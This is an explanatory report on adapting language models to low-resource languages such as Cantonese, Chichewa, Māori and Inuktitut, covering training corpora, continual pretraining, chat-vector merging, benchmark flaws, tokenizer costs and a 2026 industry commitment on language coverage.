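| Web pages in Cantonese | 42 million | 5.4% |
| Books, forums, dictionaries and other | 65 million | 8.3% |
| Total | 784 million | 100% |

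Taiwan-LLM's corpus was 45 times as large. Cheng and colleagues used web fiction because it was the only source with Cantonese passages tens of thousands of tokens long, although fiction lowered the average score in Norway's Mímir experiment.

Language models wrote part of the corpus. About 23 per cent of the Cantonese web portion consists of questions and answers that Gemini generated from the pages. Hong Kong's news is almost all in written Chinese, so the team grouped related reports, such as ten about employers who had failed to pay pension contributions, and had Gemini react to them in Cantonese as an invented person. This produced 28,478 commentaries, but the invented people had little variety. About 65 per cent were restorers of old things, some of them abstract, such as dreams and time, and another 15 per cent had some connection to coffee. Cheng and colleagues still consider the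 commentaries useful because the news stories vary.

Jiang and colleagues relied on informal writing instead. Their corpus, YueData, has more than 2 billion tokens, including 320 million from LIHKG, 350 million from restaurant reviews and 403 million from collections of sentences. CantoneseLLM v2's training data includes only about 20 million tokens from forums and social media. Some of YueData may not be Cantonese, since its language filter also accepts documents labelled as Traditional Chinese. A Qwen model trained on YueData and then finetuned wrote answers to a Cantonese question set that overlapped more with the reference answers on one measure (34.0 against 18.5) and about as much on another (12.5 against 12.3). Neither team compared different mixes of text, so it is unknown whether training on forum posts or educational pages produces a better Cantonese model.

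### Why developers keep English in the mix

A fifth is a large share of English for a Cantonese corpus. Developers usually include English text, which they call replay, to stop the model forgetting what it learned in its original pretraining. *EstLLM* (2026), which describes an Estonian adaptation of Llama 3.1, adds code and mathematics for the same purpose. English text can also improve results in the new language.

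In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued pretraining several models on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version of each model on the new language alone and one on a mix in which 20 per cent of the tokens were English. The two versions had nearly the same perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text (lower is better), but their exam scores in the new language differed much more. For Llama 2 7B in Basque, perplexity was 3.58 without English and 3.35 with it.

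| Starting model and language | Exam score before | New language only | With English | Pattern test before | New language only | With English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 27.4 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 44.7 | 20.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 29.5 | 35.2 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 42.3 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 42.2 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
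| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.5 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.7 | 26.9 | 30.8 | 44.7 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

The pattern test contains no words. A model sees lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and has to work out that the answer is always the largest number. Most exam benchmarks depend on this skill because they show a model a few solved examples before each question. When Llama 2 7B trained on Basque alone, its pattern score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. By step 100, its parameters had moved seven times as far from their starting values as those of the version trained with English as well. Including English for only the first tenth of the steps worked about as well as including it throughout for Basque and Arabic, and slightly less well for Indonesian.

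The benefit of including English text in the extra training depends on the starting model. Including English made little difference for Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque text well. Cheng and colleagues credit English text with protecting their model's general knowledge, but they did not train a version without it, and their starting model, Qwen3, was already strong in Chinese.

### Lower loss, lower scores

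CantoneseLLM v2 has an 8-billion-parameter version and a larger one, Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Cheng and colleagues trained each model on almost three passes through the corpus, then tested it on HKCanto-Eval, which has multiple-choice questions in five parts: the English exam set MMLU, its Cantonese counterpart, Hong Kong academic and professional questions, local culture, and Cantonese linguistics.

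The smaller model's average rose from 63.07 to 65.12. The team tried eight learning rates, which control how much the parameters change at each step, for the larger model. The table shows five of them.

| Peak learning rate | Final training loss | Average score | English MMLU | Hong Kong culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.83 | 67.69 | 81.33 | 65.87 |
| 0.00001 | 1.69 | 68.21 | 80.91 | 68.65 |
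| 0.000015 | 1.66 | 68.47 | 80.78 | 68.25 |
| 0.00003 | 1.59 | 67.35 | 80.43 | 68.65 |
| 0.00004 | 1.55 | 67.03 | 80.25 | 68.65 |
| 0.00005 | 1.52 | 67.65 | 79.97 | 69.05 |

Higher learning rates lowered the training loss, meaning that the model fitted the corpus more closely, but one of the lowest rates gave the best average score. The lowest rate produced nearly all of the improvement on Hong Kong culture, and higher rates mainly reduced general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers with small corpora should not use training loss to choose between models.

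The best gain is tiny, at 0.78 points. The published percentages are consistent with a culture test of 252 questions and a linguistics test of 200. If so, nine more correct answers on those two tests account for nearly all of the gain. But the culture score rose at all eight learning rates, so that part of the gain is probably real.

A model can also have a low loss and still write very poorly. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then on sample tasks. Its perplexity fell from 2.98 to 1.54, but its Chinese-to-Tibetan translations improved only from 2.2 to 6.6 on a 100-point scale of character overlap with a reference translation.

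### Adding instruction-following by arithmetic

Continual pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Teaching it to do so usually takes many sample conversations or a fluent model to imitate, and Cheng and colleagues had neither in Cantonese. They used a method called chat vector instead. Alibaba publishes Qwen3 both before and after its instruction training. Subtracting the first set of parameters from the second leaves the change that the instruction training made, and adding that change to the Cantonese model gives

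θ_new = θ_Cantonese + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

where each θ is a model's full set of parameters. This needs no training and no data. The merged 8-billion-parameter model averaged 69.51, above the 67.36 of Alibaba's official chat model. The larger one averaged 74.36 against 76.30, and lost most on English MMLU, where it sometimes failed to stop generating text.

The addition also carried over behaviour from the official models. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the merged 8-billion-parameter model did this in Simplified Chinese even when instructed to use Hong Kong Cantonese. In an arithmetic problem about a duck owner's eggs, it wrote the measure word 隻 in its Simplified form, 只, which means "only" in Hong Kong. The larger merged model began its reasoning in Cantonese but slipped into the vocabulary of written Chinese. Both models reached the correct answer, 18 dollars.

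### Teaching the models to reason in Cantonese

No large collection of Cantonese reasoning existed, so the finetuning data combined machine-translated reasoning from other languages with English material and Cantonese tasks. The smaller model lost 20.5 points and the larger one lost 12.5.

| Stage | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's official chat model | 67.36 | 76.30 |
| Cantonese model plus chat vector | 69.51 | 74.36 |
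| After finetuning | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After training on preferred answers | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After reward training | 62.80 | 73.16 |

The two model sizes failed in different ways. The team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's training examples to preserve its ability to answer directly. After training, the smaller model left its reasoning empty in 64.5 per cent of responses. The larger model reasoned on every benchmark question, but on a quarter of them it repeated phrases such as 但係等等 ("but wait") until it reached the length limit, often after it had found the right answer. Its culture score barely changed, so it had kept its knowledge of Hong Kong.

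Next, the team had each model produce several responses to the same question and trained it to prefer the better ones, as scored by a Gemini model. This mostly fixed the empty reasoning but made the models write longer responses. The benchmark requires a single letter as the answer, and the share of the larger model's responses that were just a letter fell from 99 per cent after the merge to 70 per cent after finetuning and 10 per cent after this step. The scoring program looks for the letter at the start of a response, so it marked some correct answers wrong.

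The last stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score was

R = m × g × (½ correctness + ½ other qualities)

where g is 1 if the response contains exactly one non-empty block of reasoning, at the start, and 0 otherwise. The other qualities include the length of the reasoning and of the answer. The multiplier m depends on language and script. For a question that calls for Cantonese, reasoning in Cantonese keeps the full score, reasoning in written Chinese keeps a tenth, and text mainly in Latin letters gets nothing. A response also gets nothing if a fifth or more of its Chinese characters are on a list of Simplified forms. Cheng and colleagues multiplied because a bonus for Cantonese would have made up only an eighth of the score. The model could then have given up the bonus and kept reasoning in written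 Chinese.

This stage took 1,697 hours of GPU time, six times as much as the two before it, and raised the larger model's score to 73.16, which is 1.2 points below the merged model's and 3.1 below Alibaba's. The smaller model recovered much less. On Hong Kong culture, the finished larger model scored 65.06 and Alibaba's scored 68.65, so the benchmark no longer shows any gain in local knowledge.

The training did change the language the models used. Cheng and colleagues report that both finished models reasoned and answered in Cantonese on eight sample prompts. During the smaller model's training, the multiplier came close to its maximum on every kind of task except programming, where it reached 0.76. Cantonese remained harder for the models to reason in. Midway through this stage, the larger model succeeded in 63 per cent of its attempts at a set of mathematics problems in English and 38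 per cent in Cantonese translation.

### Sorting languages by the text they have

*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche et al., 2026) proposes choosing a method by how much text a language has, measured by its word count in FineWeb2.

| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Translate questions into English and answers back |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Continual pretraining, then finetuning |
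| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Finetuning |
| High | Over 100 billion | Finetuning, if anything |

This is more practical than the scale of Joshi and colleagues, which counts datasets and Wikipedia pages, because it leads directly to a decision. But it repeats FineWeb2's mistakes. Middle High German, for example, falls in the "low" tier because of mislabelled pages. Before relying on a language's tier, a developer should have someone who reads the language check a sample.

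Chichewa and Māori are in the low tier. For each, Zamir and colleagues built a corpus of three equal parts, with 433 million tokens in total for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori:

- **Native text:** pages from FineWeb2, which OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote for clarity.
- **Translated text:** English educational pages, rewritten by a smaller model and then translated by machine.
- **English text:** educational pages, also rewritten.

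Under the rewriting instructions, GPT-5 had to fix grammar, remove harmful material and elaborate on each topic, so that the result was never shorter than the original. It also had to leave quotations from scripture unchanged. Much of the text in the smallest FineWeb2 corpora is biblical, so these quotations may be the largest body of unaltered human prose in the mix.

The team continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 models on this text, finetuned them on sample instructions, and merged in Google's own instruction training with the same kind of arithmetic as Cheng and colleagues. They weighted the change from the language training at 60 per cent and the change from Google's training at 40 per cent. The table shows the finished models' average scores on 12 benchmarks.

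| Model | Chichewa | Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 35.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| BYOL 4B | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 45.5 |
| BYOL 12B | 55.5 | 52.3 |

The adapted 4-billion-parameter models beat Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly seven times their size, and their English scores did not fall. They are still weak in absolute terms. The larger Chichewa model solved 41 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, two points more than Gemma.

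Merging also restored some of Google's safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements, Gemma 3 4B scored 81.5, the finetuned Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged model 77.6. ToxiGen and the team's other two safety tests are in English, so the results don't show how the model responds to harmful requests in Chichewa.

### Which text helped

Zamir and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model on four versions of the corpus before any finetuning, a kind of comparison that Cheng and colleagues did not make.

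| Text used for continual pretraining | Chichewa average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3 4B) | 39.95 | 65.17 |
| Raw Chichewa | 48.77 | 64.58 |
| Rewritten Chichewa | 49.44 | 65.24 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.60 | 65.37 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English, and translated text | 51.82 | 65.29 |

Raw web pages produced about three quarters of the total gain. Rewriting them added 0.67 points and including English text added only 0.16, so this evidence doesn't clearly justify either. The small effect of English fits the results of Elhady and colleagues for Llama 3.1 and suggests that recent models lose less when adapted to a new language. Translated text added 2.2 points, the largest gain after the raw pages, but it also made the corpus larger, so part of its effect may come from the extra training.

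Microsoft's Azure Translator produced the synthetic Chichewa and also translated nine of the eleven question sets that Zamir and colleagues used to test the models. A model trained on Azure's Chichewa may therefore do better on questions in the same style without understanding ordinary Chichewa any better. Professional translators produced the other two sets, one on general knowledge and one on reading comprehension. The table compares the average gains from continual pretraining, in percentage points, on the machine-translated and professionally translated sets.

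| Model | Two sets translated by professionals | Nine sets translated by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chichewa, 4B | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Chichewa, 12B | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Māori, 4B | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Māori, 12B | 4.2 | 6.8 |

The Chichewa models gained two to three times as much on the machine-translated questions as on the professionally translated ones. The two sets cover different subjects, which could explain some of this gap, and the smaller Māori model has no such gap. Still, the gains on professionally translated questions are the safer estimate of the improvement a speaker would notice, and they are modest for the 12-billion-parameter Chichewa model.

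Zamir and colleagues used a round-trip test to choose Azure Translator. Each system translated 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, and the researchers compared the results with the originals using BLEU. Azure scored 44.9 and Google Translate 42.4. The test needs no Chichewa reference translations, but stiff, word-for-word Chichewa can score as well as natural Chichewa because it can be just as easy to translate back into English.

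### What translated text leaves out

Translation is attractive because English supplies as much text as a developer is able to translate. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes the largest attempt, which translated 100 billion tokens of English web text into 36 languages and produced 4.8 trillion tokens. For the languages with the least text, the translations contain more than ten times as much text as HPLT 3.0 collected from the web. But every language gets the same documents, and their names, places and jokes come from English-language websites. A model trained on the Estonian translations can learn the language's grammar but very little about Estonia.

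Translated text also has a smaller vocabulary than native writing and keeps traces of the source language, a style linguists call translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that small models trained on English text machine-translated from 24 languages were worse at predicting original English and at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Translating into English is easier than translating into Chichewa, so training on translated text probably does more damage in a low-resource language.

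Native text seems to correct some of the patterns that models learn from machine-translated text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) describes Indonesian and Tamil models trained first on machine-translated text and then on a smaller amount of native text (1 billion tokens for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil). They predicted native text better than models trained only on the same native text, and the Tamil model also beat one trained on 5 billion native tokens. Models trained on native text were still much better at detecting toxic comments, which depends on local culture. Zamir and colleagues mixed native and translated text instead of saving the native text for last, so their models may have kept more of the patterns of translated text than necessary.

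Developers can limit or leave out their own synthetic text because their records label it, unlike the machine translations that volunteers left on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Once the text is published and others copy it, developers can no longer rely on those records to filter it.

### Inuktitut through English

Zamir and colleagues consider direct training infeasible for languages with under five million words of text. Their example is Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. They trained two small models to translate between English and Inuktitut, one in each direction, mostly on 1.3 million sentence pairs from the debates of Nunavut's legislature, with some news, children's books and machine-made pairs. Averaged over four test sets, the models scored 32.8 on BLEU into English and 16.3 into Inuktitut, compared with 29.2 and 11.9 for Azure Translator.

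Translating exam questions from Inuktitut into English before giving them to three OpenAI models raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5. The models only had to answer with a letter, so the experiment tested only translation into English, the easier direction. A person who asks for advice also needs the reply translated into Inuktitut, and translation scores in that direction were half as high. The training text comes largely from parliamentary debates, which adds to the risk of error when someone asks about a sick child.

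### What the two projects gained

The averages below come from different benchmarks, so only the changes can be compared across languages.

| | Cantonese, 30B | Chichewa, 12B | Māori, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 784 million | 433 million | 745 million |
| Before and after continual pretraining | 67.7 → 68.5 | 50.7 → 57.3 | 44.9 → 51.8 |
| Official chat model and finished model | 76.3 → 73.2 | 44.5 → 55.5 | 42.8 → 52.3 |

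Continual pretraining improved scores eight times as much for Chichewa as for Cantonese, with little more than half the text. This is probably because the starting models differed. Qwen3 had already learned the facts tested in HKCanto-Eval from Chinese and English, and could read the questions. Gemma 3 12B could barely translate into Chichewa, with a BLEU score of 9.7, so it learned a great deal from a modest amount of text. In both projects, the larger model gained less than the smaller one (0.8 versus 2.1 points for Cantonese, and 6.6 versus 11.9 for Chichewa).

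Multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of progress toward the Cantonese team's other goals. On HKCanto-Eval, a model can reason in the wrong language or script and still get full marks for choosing the right letter, as the merged models did. After the later stages, a model that could answer correctly might get no marks because its response began with a sentence instead of a letter. The finished models can also translate between written Chinese and Cantonese and help select training text, but the benchmark does not test these skills.

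Zamir and colleagues tested written answers by giving their models and competitors 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 chose the better of each pair of answers. The 12-billion-parameter Chichewa model won 49 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and the 4-billion-parameter one won 30 per cent. But GPT-5 had also rewritten the Chichewa text used to train the BYOL models, so it may have preferred answers that resembled its own writing, a bias that a panel of Chichewa speakers would not have.

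## How large the gap between languages is in 2026

The gap between a model's quality in English and in Chichewa depends heavily on the model, and researchers rarely test the newest ones. Most studies that appeared in 2026 tested models from 2024 and 2025, so they probably overstate the gap in the best current systems. Most also cover only languages with a fair amount of edited text, which leaves out many of the speakers for whom the gap is likely to be widest.

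### The World Bank's figures

A chart by the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (21 August 2026) plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of all addresses, and languages of poorer countries have few even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Mahler concludes that models are often not accurate enough to be useful in those languages, but the article contains no accuracy scores, so he is inferring this from the amount of text.

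The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the average accuracy gap between English and French on one side and 16 African languages on the other at about 45 percentage points, across tests of language understanding, mathematics and general knowledge. The passage names no models. The tasks and the number of languages match IrokoBench, a test set that David Adelani and colleagues published in 2024, so the models are probably about two years old. An average over many models also hides how much better the strongest ones were. The same chapter reports that ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 per cent of sentences in Hausa, a language spoken by 94 million people in Nigeria, but gives no version number. ChatGPT has run on many models since 2022, so the figure does not show how the current one performs.

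Richer countries use AI far more, but language is only one of the reasons. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. They list connectivity, digital skills and computing power as obstacles alongside language. In the poorest countries, a 5 GB mobile package costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's budget, and a chatbot with better Hausa won't help a Hausa speaker who can't afford the data.

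Speakers' income also affects how much a company stands to gain from serving a language. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) estimates the economic output behind European languages by multiplying each country's GDP by the share of its people who speak the language. Danish has 5.6 million speakers and Bulgarian has 5.7 million, but the estimate is $399 billion for Danish and $101 billion for Bulgarian.

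*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares how often people type to a chatbot in each language with the average score of 15 models in that language on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions translated from English. Languages in which the models averaged below about 65 per cent, Arabic among them, were generally used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. The models scored considerably lower in African languages than in the rest, and those languages hardly appeared in the usage data.

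Users may be avoiding languages that models handle badly, but they can have other reasons to write in English. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use four languages, held one chatbot conversation about university life and another about local food and culture. English dominated both, but the combined share of messages in Spanish and Papiamentu, the islands' Creole language, rose from 15 per cent in the conversation about university life to 24 per cent in the one about food and culture. The students said they were at least as comfortable switching languages with the chatbot as with a person, so habit may explain some of their use of English.

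### Comprehension in twelve languages

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues tested reading comprehension with short puzzles that people find easy in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026). In one, a model reads that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The researchers adapted the puzzles from English into 11 other languages, recruited 40 native speakers of each, and ran each model 40 times per language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the languages.

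| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

Only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian matched human performance. None of the three models did best in English. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has a small fraction of the text.

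The amount of text explains little here. Japanese has 5.7 per cent of web addresses by the World Bank's count, more than Spanish, and is in the top class of the Joshi scale. Yet the models scored only slightly above chance on yes-or-no questions in Japanese. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy followed a language's similarity to Spanish more closely than its similarity to English, and that the number of speakers mattered mainly for languages in non-Latin scripts. These explanations deserve little weight because they rest on only 12 languages, while the statistical test behind them counts thousands of separate answers.

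The study also provides little evidence about low-resource languages, since Catalan is the least-resourced of the 12 it covers. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Grammar and translation in smaller languages

The grammar-atlas test by Arčon and colleagues covers 2,660 languages, including much smaller ones. Its best model was again GPT-4o. The atlas has gaps in its records of small languages, and a score based on only ten recorded features is noisy. To check that these gaps did not cause the link between accuracy and digital presence, the researchers repeated the comparison on 100 languages for which the atlas records at least 95 of its 192 features. Questions about vocabulary were the easiest, and those about sound systems were among the hardest, perhaps because people seldom write about the sounds of a language online.

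Every model beat random guessing, but a model can score above chance by knowing what most languages do, without knowing anything about the language in the question. The test is therefore better evidence of how little models know about grammar in general than of a gap between languages.

Moore and colleagues tested models from 2025 on Ghanaian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.9 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 24.9, GPT-4.1 with 23.2, and Kimi K2, the best model with downloadable weights, with 20.9. The average score across all 19 models ranged by language from 11.7 for Nkonya to 25.7 for Siwu.

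Siwu is one of the country's smaller languages, so its first place is surprising if the amount of text determines the score. The test compares each translation with one published Bible. Some Bible translations may follow the English more closely than others, or models may have memorized some better. The low absolute scores are more informative than the ranking, though they understate the quality of a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

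Elizabeth Kelly, who heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, acknowledged in September 2026 that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular", according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026).

### Can software catch the wrong answers?

Errors in Bengali would do less harm if software could flag them. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models from Mistral and Meta, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the same questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some questions were about capitals, countries and official languages, and the rest were multiple-choice questions in the sciences and humanities. The largest model, Llama 70B, correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German,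 but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

The study counted every wrong answer as a hallucination and tested three ways of detecting one. The first trains a small classifier on the model's internal values as the model begins its answer. The other two ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of hallucination. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a random right one.

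Models' accuracy fell sharply in the lower-resource languages, as expected. Error detectors lost much less accuracy, often several times less, and in some cases worked better than in English. The detector that reads the model's internal values did best. When a model gets a Bengali question wrong, its internal values therefore often show some sign of uncertainty, even though its written answer sounds confident.

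The classifier still needs examples of right and wrong answers in the target language, because it did poorly on other languages when Datta and colleagues trained it only on English. Bengali has enough speakers and datasets for someone to produce those examples, but it is far larger than most of the languages compared here, and nobody has shown that the method works for Dagbani or Māori. Models' safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, is also less reliable in low-resource languages.

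### Near-perfect scores

However, a good deal of evidence suggests that large models have nearly closed the gap for languages with a reasonable supply of text. The best Gemini model in OpenTWBench scored 96.4 per cent on Taiwan's national examinations, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored within two points of people on Taiwanese expressions.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for a rare and difficult piece of grammar. Words such as "anymore" are normal after a negative ("She does not drink milk anymore") and wrong without one. The researchers built 12,866 pairs of sentences in 33 languages, one correct and one with the negative removed or replaced, and checked which of the two each model gave the higher probability. Random guessing would pick the correct sentence 50 per cent of the time.

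They also ran two kinds of simple baseline. Goldfish models are small networks, each trained on a single language, here with 100 megabytes of text. A 5-gram model is simpler still and predicts each word only from the four words before it.

| Language | Pairs | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | Goldfish | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 86.3 | 62.3 |
| Belarusian | 171 | 98.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.4 |
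| Armenian | 42 | 97.6 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Czech | 1,213 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 52.8 |
| Dutch | 1,771 | 95.8 | 75.7 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Finnish | 400 | 95.0 | 79.5 | 95.2 | 89.5 |

In these languages, Gemma 3 27B scores at most about four points lower than in English, while Qwen3 8B scores up to 22 points lower. Gemma 3 dates from 2025 and is small compared with the leading commercial models. On this evidence, the gap between English and Czech occurs mostly in cheap models. It still matters, because a clinic or school with little money will use a cheap model.

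The 33 languages are not a fair sample, however. All but one of the languages Güven and colleagues used have at least 100,000 words of text annotated for grammar, and almost no African language has that much. Even among the 33, multilingual models did worst in the languages with fewer resources.

### What the benchmarks get wrong

Errors in the tests can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Datta and colleagues translated their factual questions with GPT-4o-mini and checked 600 of the translations by hand. About one in ten was faulty, mostly because of variant spellings of names. Their scoring program, which searches the model's reply for the expected answer, agreed with human judges more than 95 per cent of the time in English but just over 88 per cent in the other languages. A model that knew every answer could therefore score several points lower in Urdu than in English.

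Translated tests can also overstate a model's ability. BYOL's Chichewa models gained much more on machine-translated questions than on professionally translated ones, probably in part because they had trained on output from the same machine translation system. Translated questions also keep the subjects of the English originals, so a good score in Yoruba may reflect knowledge of American law but not Nigerian law.

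Multiple-choice tests hide poor writing because a model only has to pick a letter. TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), a press release from August, reports weak results for leading models in some of the 30 languages tested. The company was promoting its own benchmark, and "worse than a coin flip" means worse than guessing only if each question has two possible answers. The claim is still a reason to test what models write as well as what they recognise.

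Many benchmarks lack a simple baseline, and the Finnish results in the table above show why one is useful. Qwen3 32B scored 88.2 per cent on the Finnish pairs, but the 5-gram model scored 89.5, so Qwen's score does not by itself show a decent command of the language. The Goldfish model, trained on 100 megabytes of text, matched Gemma 3 27B. In Czech the 5-gram model was close to guessing, so Gemma's 97.2 per cent there reflects real knowledge. The Ghanaian test had no such baseline, because Moore and colleagues compared language models only with one another. They cite older work by Robinson and colleagues in which ChatGPT did worse than conventional translation software in 84 per cent of 204 languages.

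The sample sizes are often tiny too. BLiMPPI has 55 Danish pairs, so one pair is worth nearly two points, and six Indonesian ones.

Most languages have no benchmark. Before Moore and colleagues' test, 42 of the 43 Ghanaian languages had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. FLORES-200, the best-known one, includes about 40 of the more than 2,000 languages that the World Bank counts in Africa. Lists of supported languages are no substitute for benchmarks. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* notes that Meta claims speech recognition for 1,600 languages, but that such figures have not meant the tools are reliable when local communities use them. It mentions mistranslated medical and agricultural advice.

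### The same sentence at a higher price

Developers usually pay for commercial models by the token, so the same content costs more in languages that need more tokens to express it. Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues (2024) calculated for the World Bank that about 1.5 billion people, mostly speakers of languages from lower-middle-income countries, could pay four to six times as much as English speakers to use OpenAI's models.

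Newer tokenizers have greatly reduced the gap in token counts between languages. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages under both its old tokenizer and the new one, which it kept through GPT-5.

| Language | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
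| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

Suppose a million tokens cost two dollars and a service processes this greeting a million times. With the old tokenizer, it would pay 54 dollars in English and 318 in Telugu, or 5.9 times as much. With the new one, it would pay 48 and 90 dollars, a ratio of 1.9. A model that can hold 100,000 tokens at once can fit about 4,200 copies of the greeting in English and 2,200 in Telugu, so the start of a Telugu conversation no longer fits after roughly half as many messages. Telugu replies also take nearly twice as long, because the model produces them one token at a time.

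The greeting is probably a favorable example, because it consists of common words and OpenAI chose it to advertise the improvement. All the languages in the table have far more text than Chichewa or Twi, whose words a tokenizer is more likely to split.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on exam questions in 16 African languages. The ten models whose tokenizers they could examine were less accurate in languages whose words were split into more tokens, and this held in all 50 combinations of model and exam subject. This doesn't prove that the splitting causes the errors, because a shortage of text could produce both. Bush and colleagues cite work in which the differences between languages shrank considerably once researchers equalised tokenisation and the amount of training data, which suggests that the languages themselves are not harder to learn.

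### The September 2026 commitment

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a joint commitment to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in today's models to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports 60 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, NVIDIA and the OpenAI Foundation, research groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat, a Senegalese ministry, Unicef, the World Bank and an archbishop.

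Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. Their absence is serious because people who adapt a model to a small language need one they can download, and many have started from Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

The Gates Foundation's commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, is not binding. It covers four areas of work: open language data, honest measurement of progress, usable tools, and safe delivery. It sets no sum of money, list of languages, targets for individual signatories or penalties. It also doesn't define how well a tool must work before a speaker counts as able to use it, so with a loose enough definition, some signatories could claim to have met much of the goal already. The foundation says the coalition will settle its structure and governance over the coming year. According to ABC News, a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and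 the foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, developers of leading models agreed to test them in more languages. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* describes the commitment as clear but nonbinding.

The goal has some funding. A week before the announcement, the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming. In May, it had agreed to a four-year, $200 million partnership with Anthropic that includes work on African languages, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education* (2026). Anthropic is providing its half as staff support and Claude usage credits.

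Collecting data can be cheap by comparison. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and the country's research network signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. These increased the supply of good Chichewa recordings from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of under ten dollars an hour and less than 100,000 dollars in total. But the agreements release the recordings only to researchers, for noncommercial use. A paid subscription for companies, meant to compensate the people who made the recordings, is still in preparation. The September commitment calls for openly licensed data that every developer can use, and its signatories have not yet said how this would fit with agreements like Malawi's.
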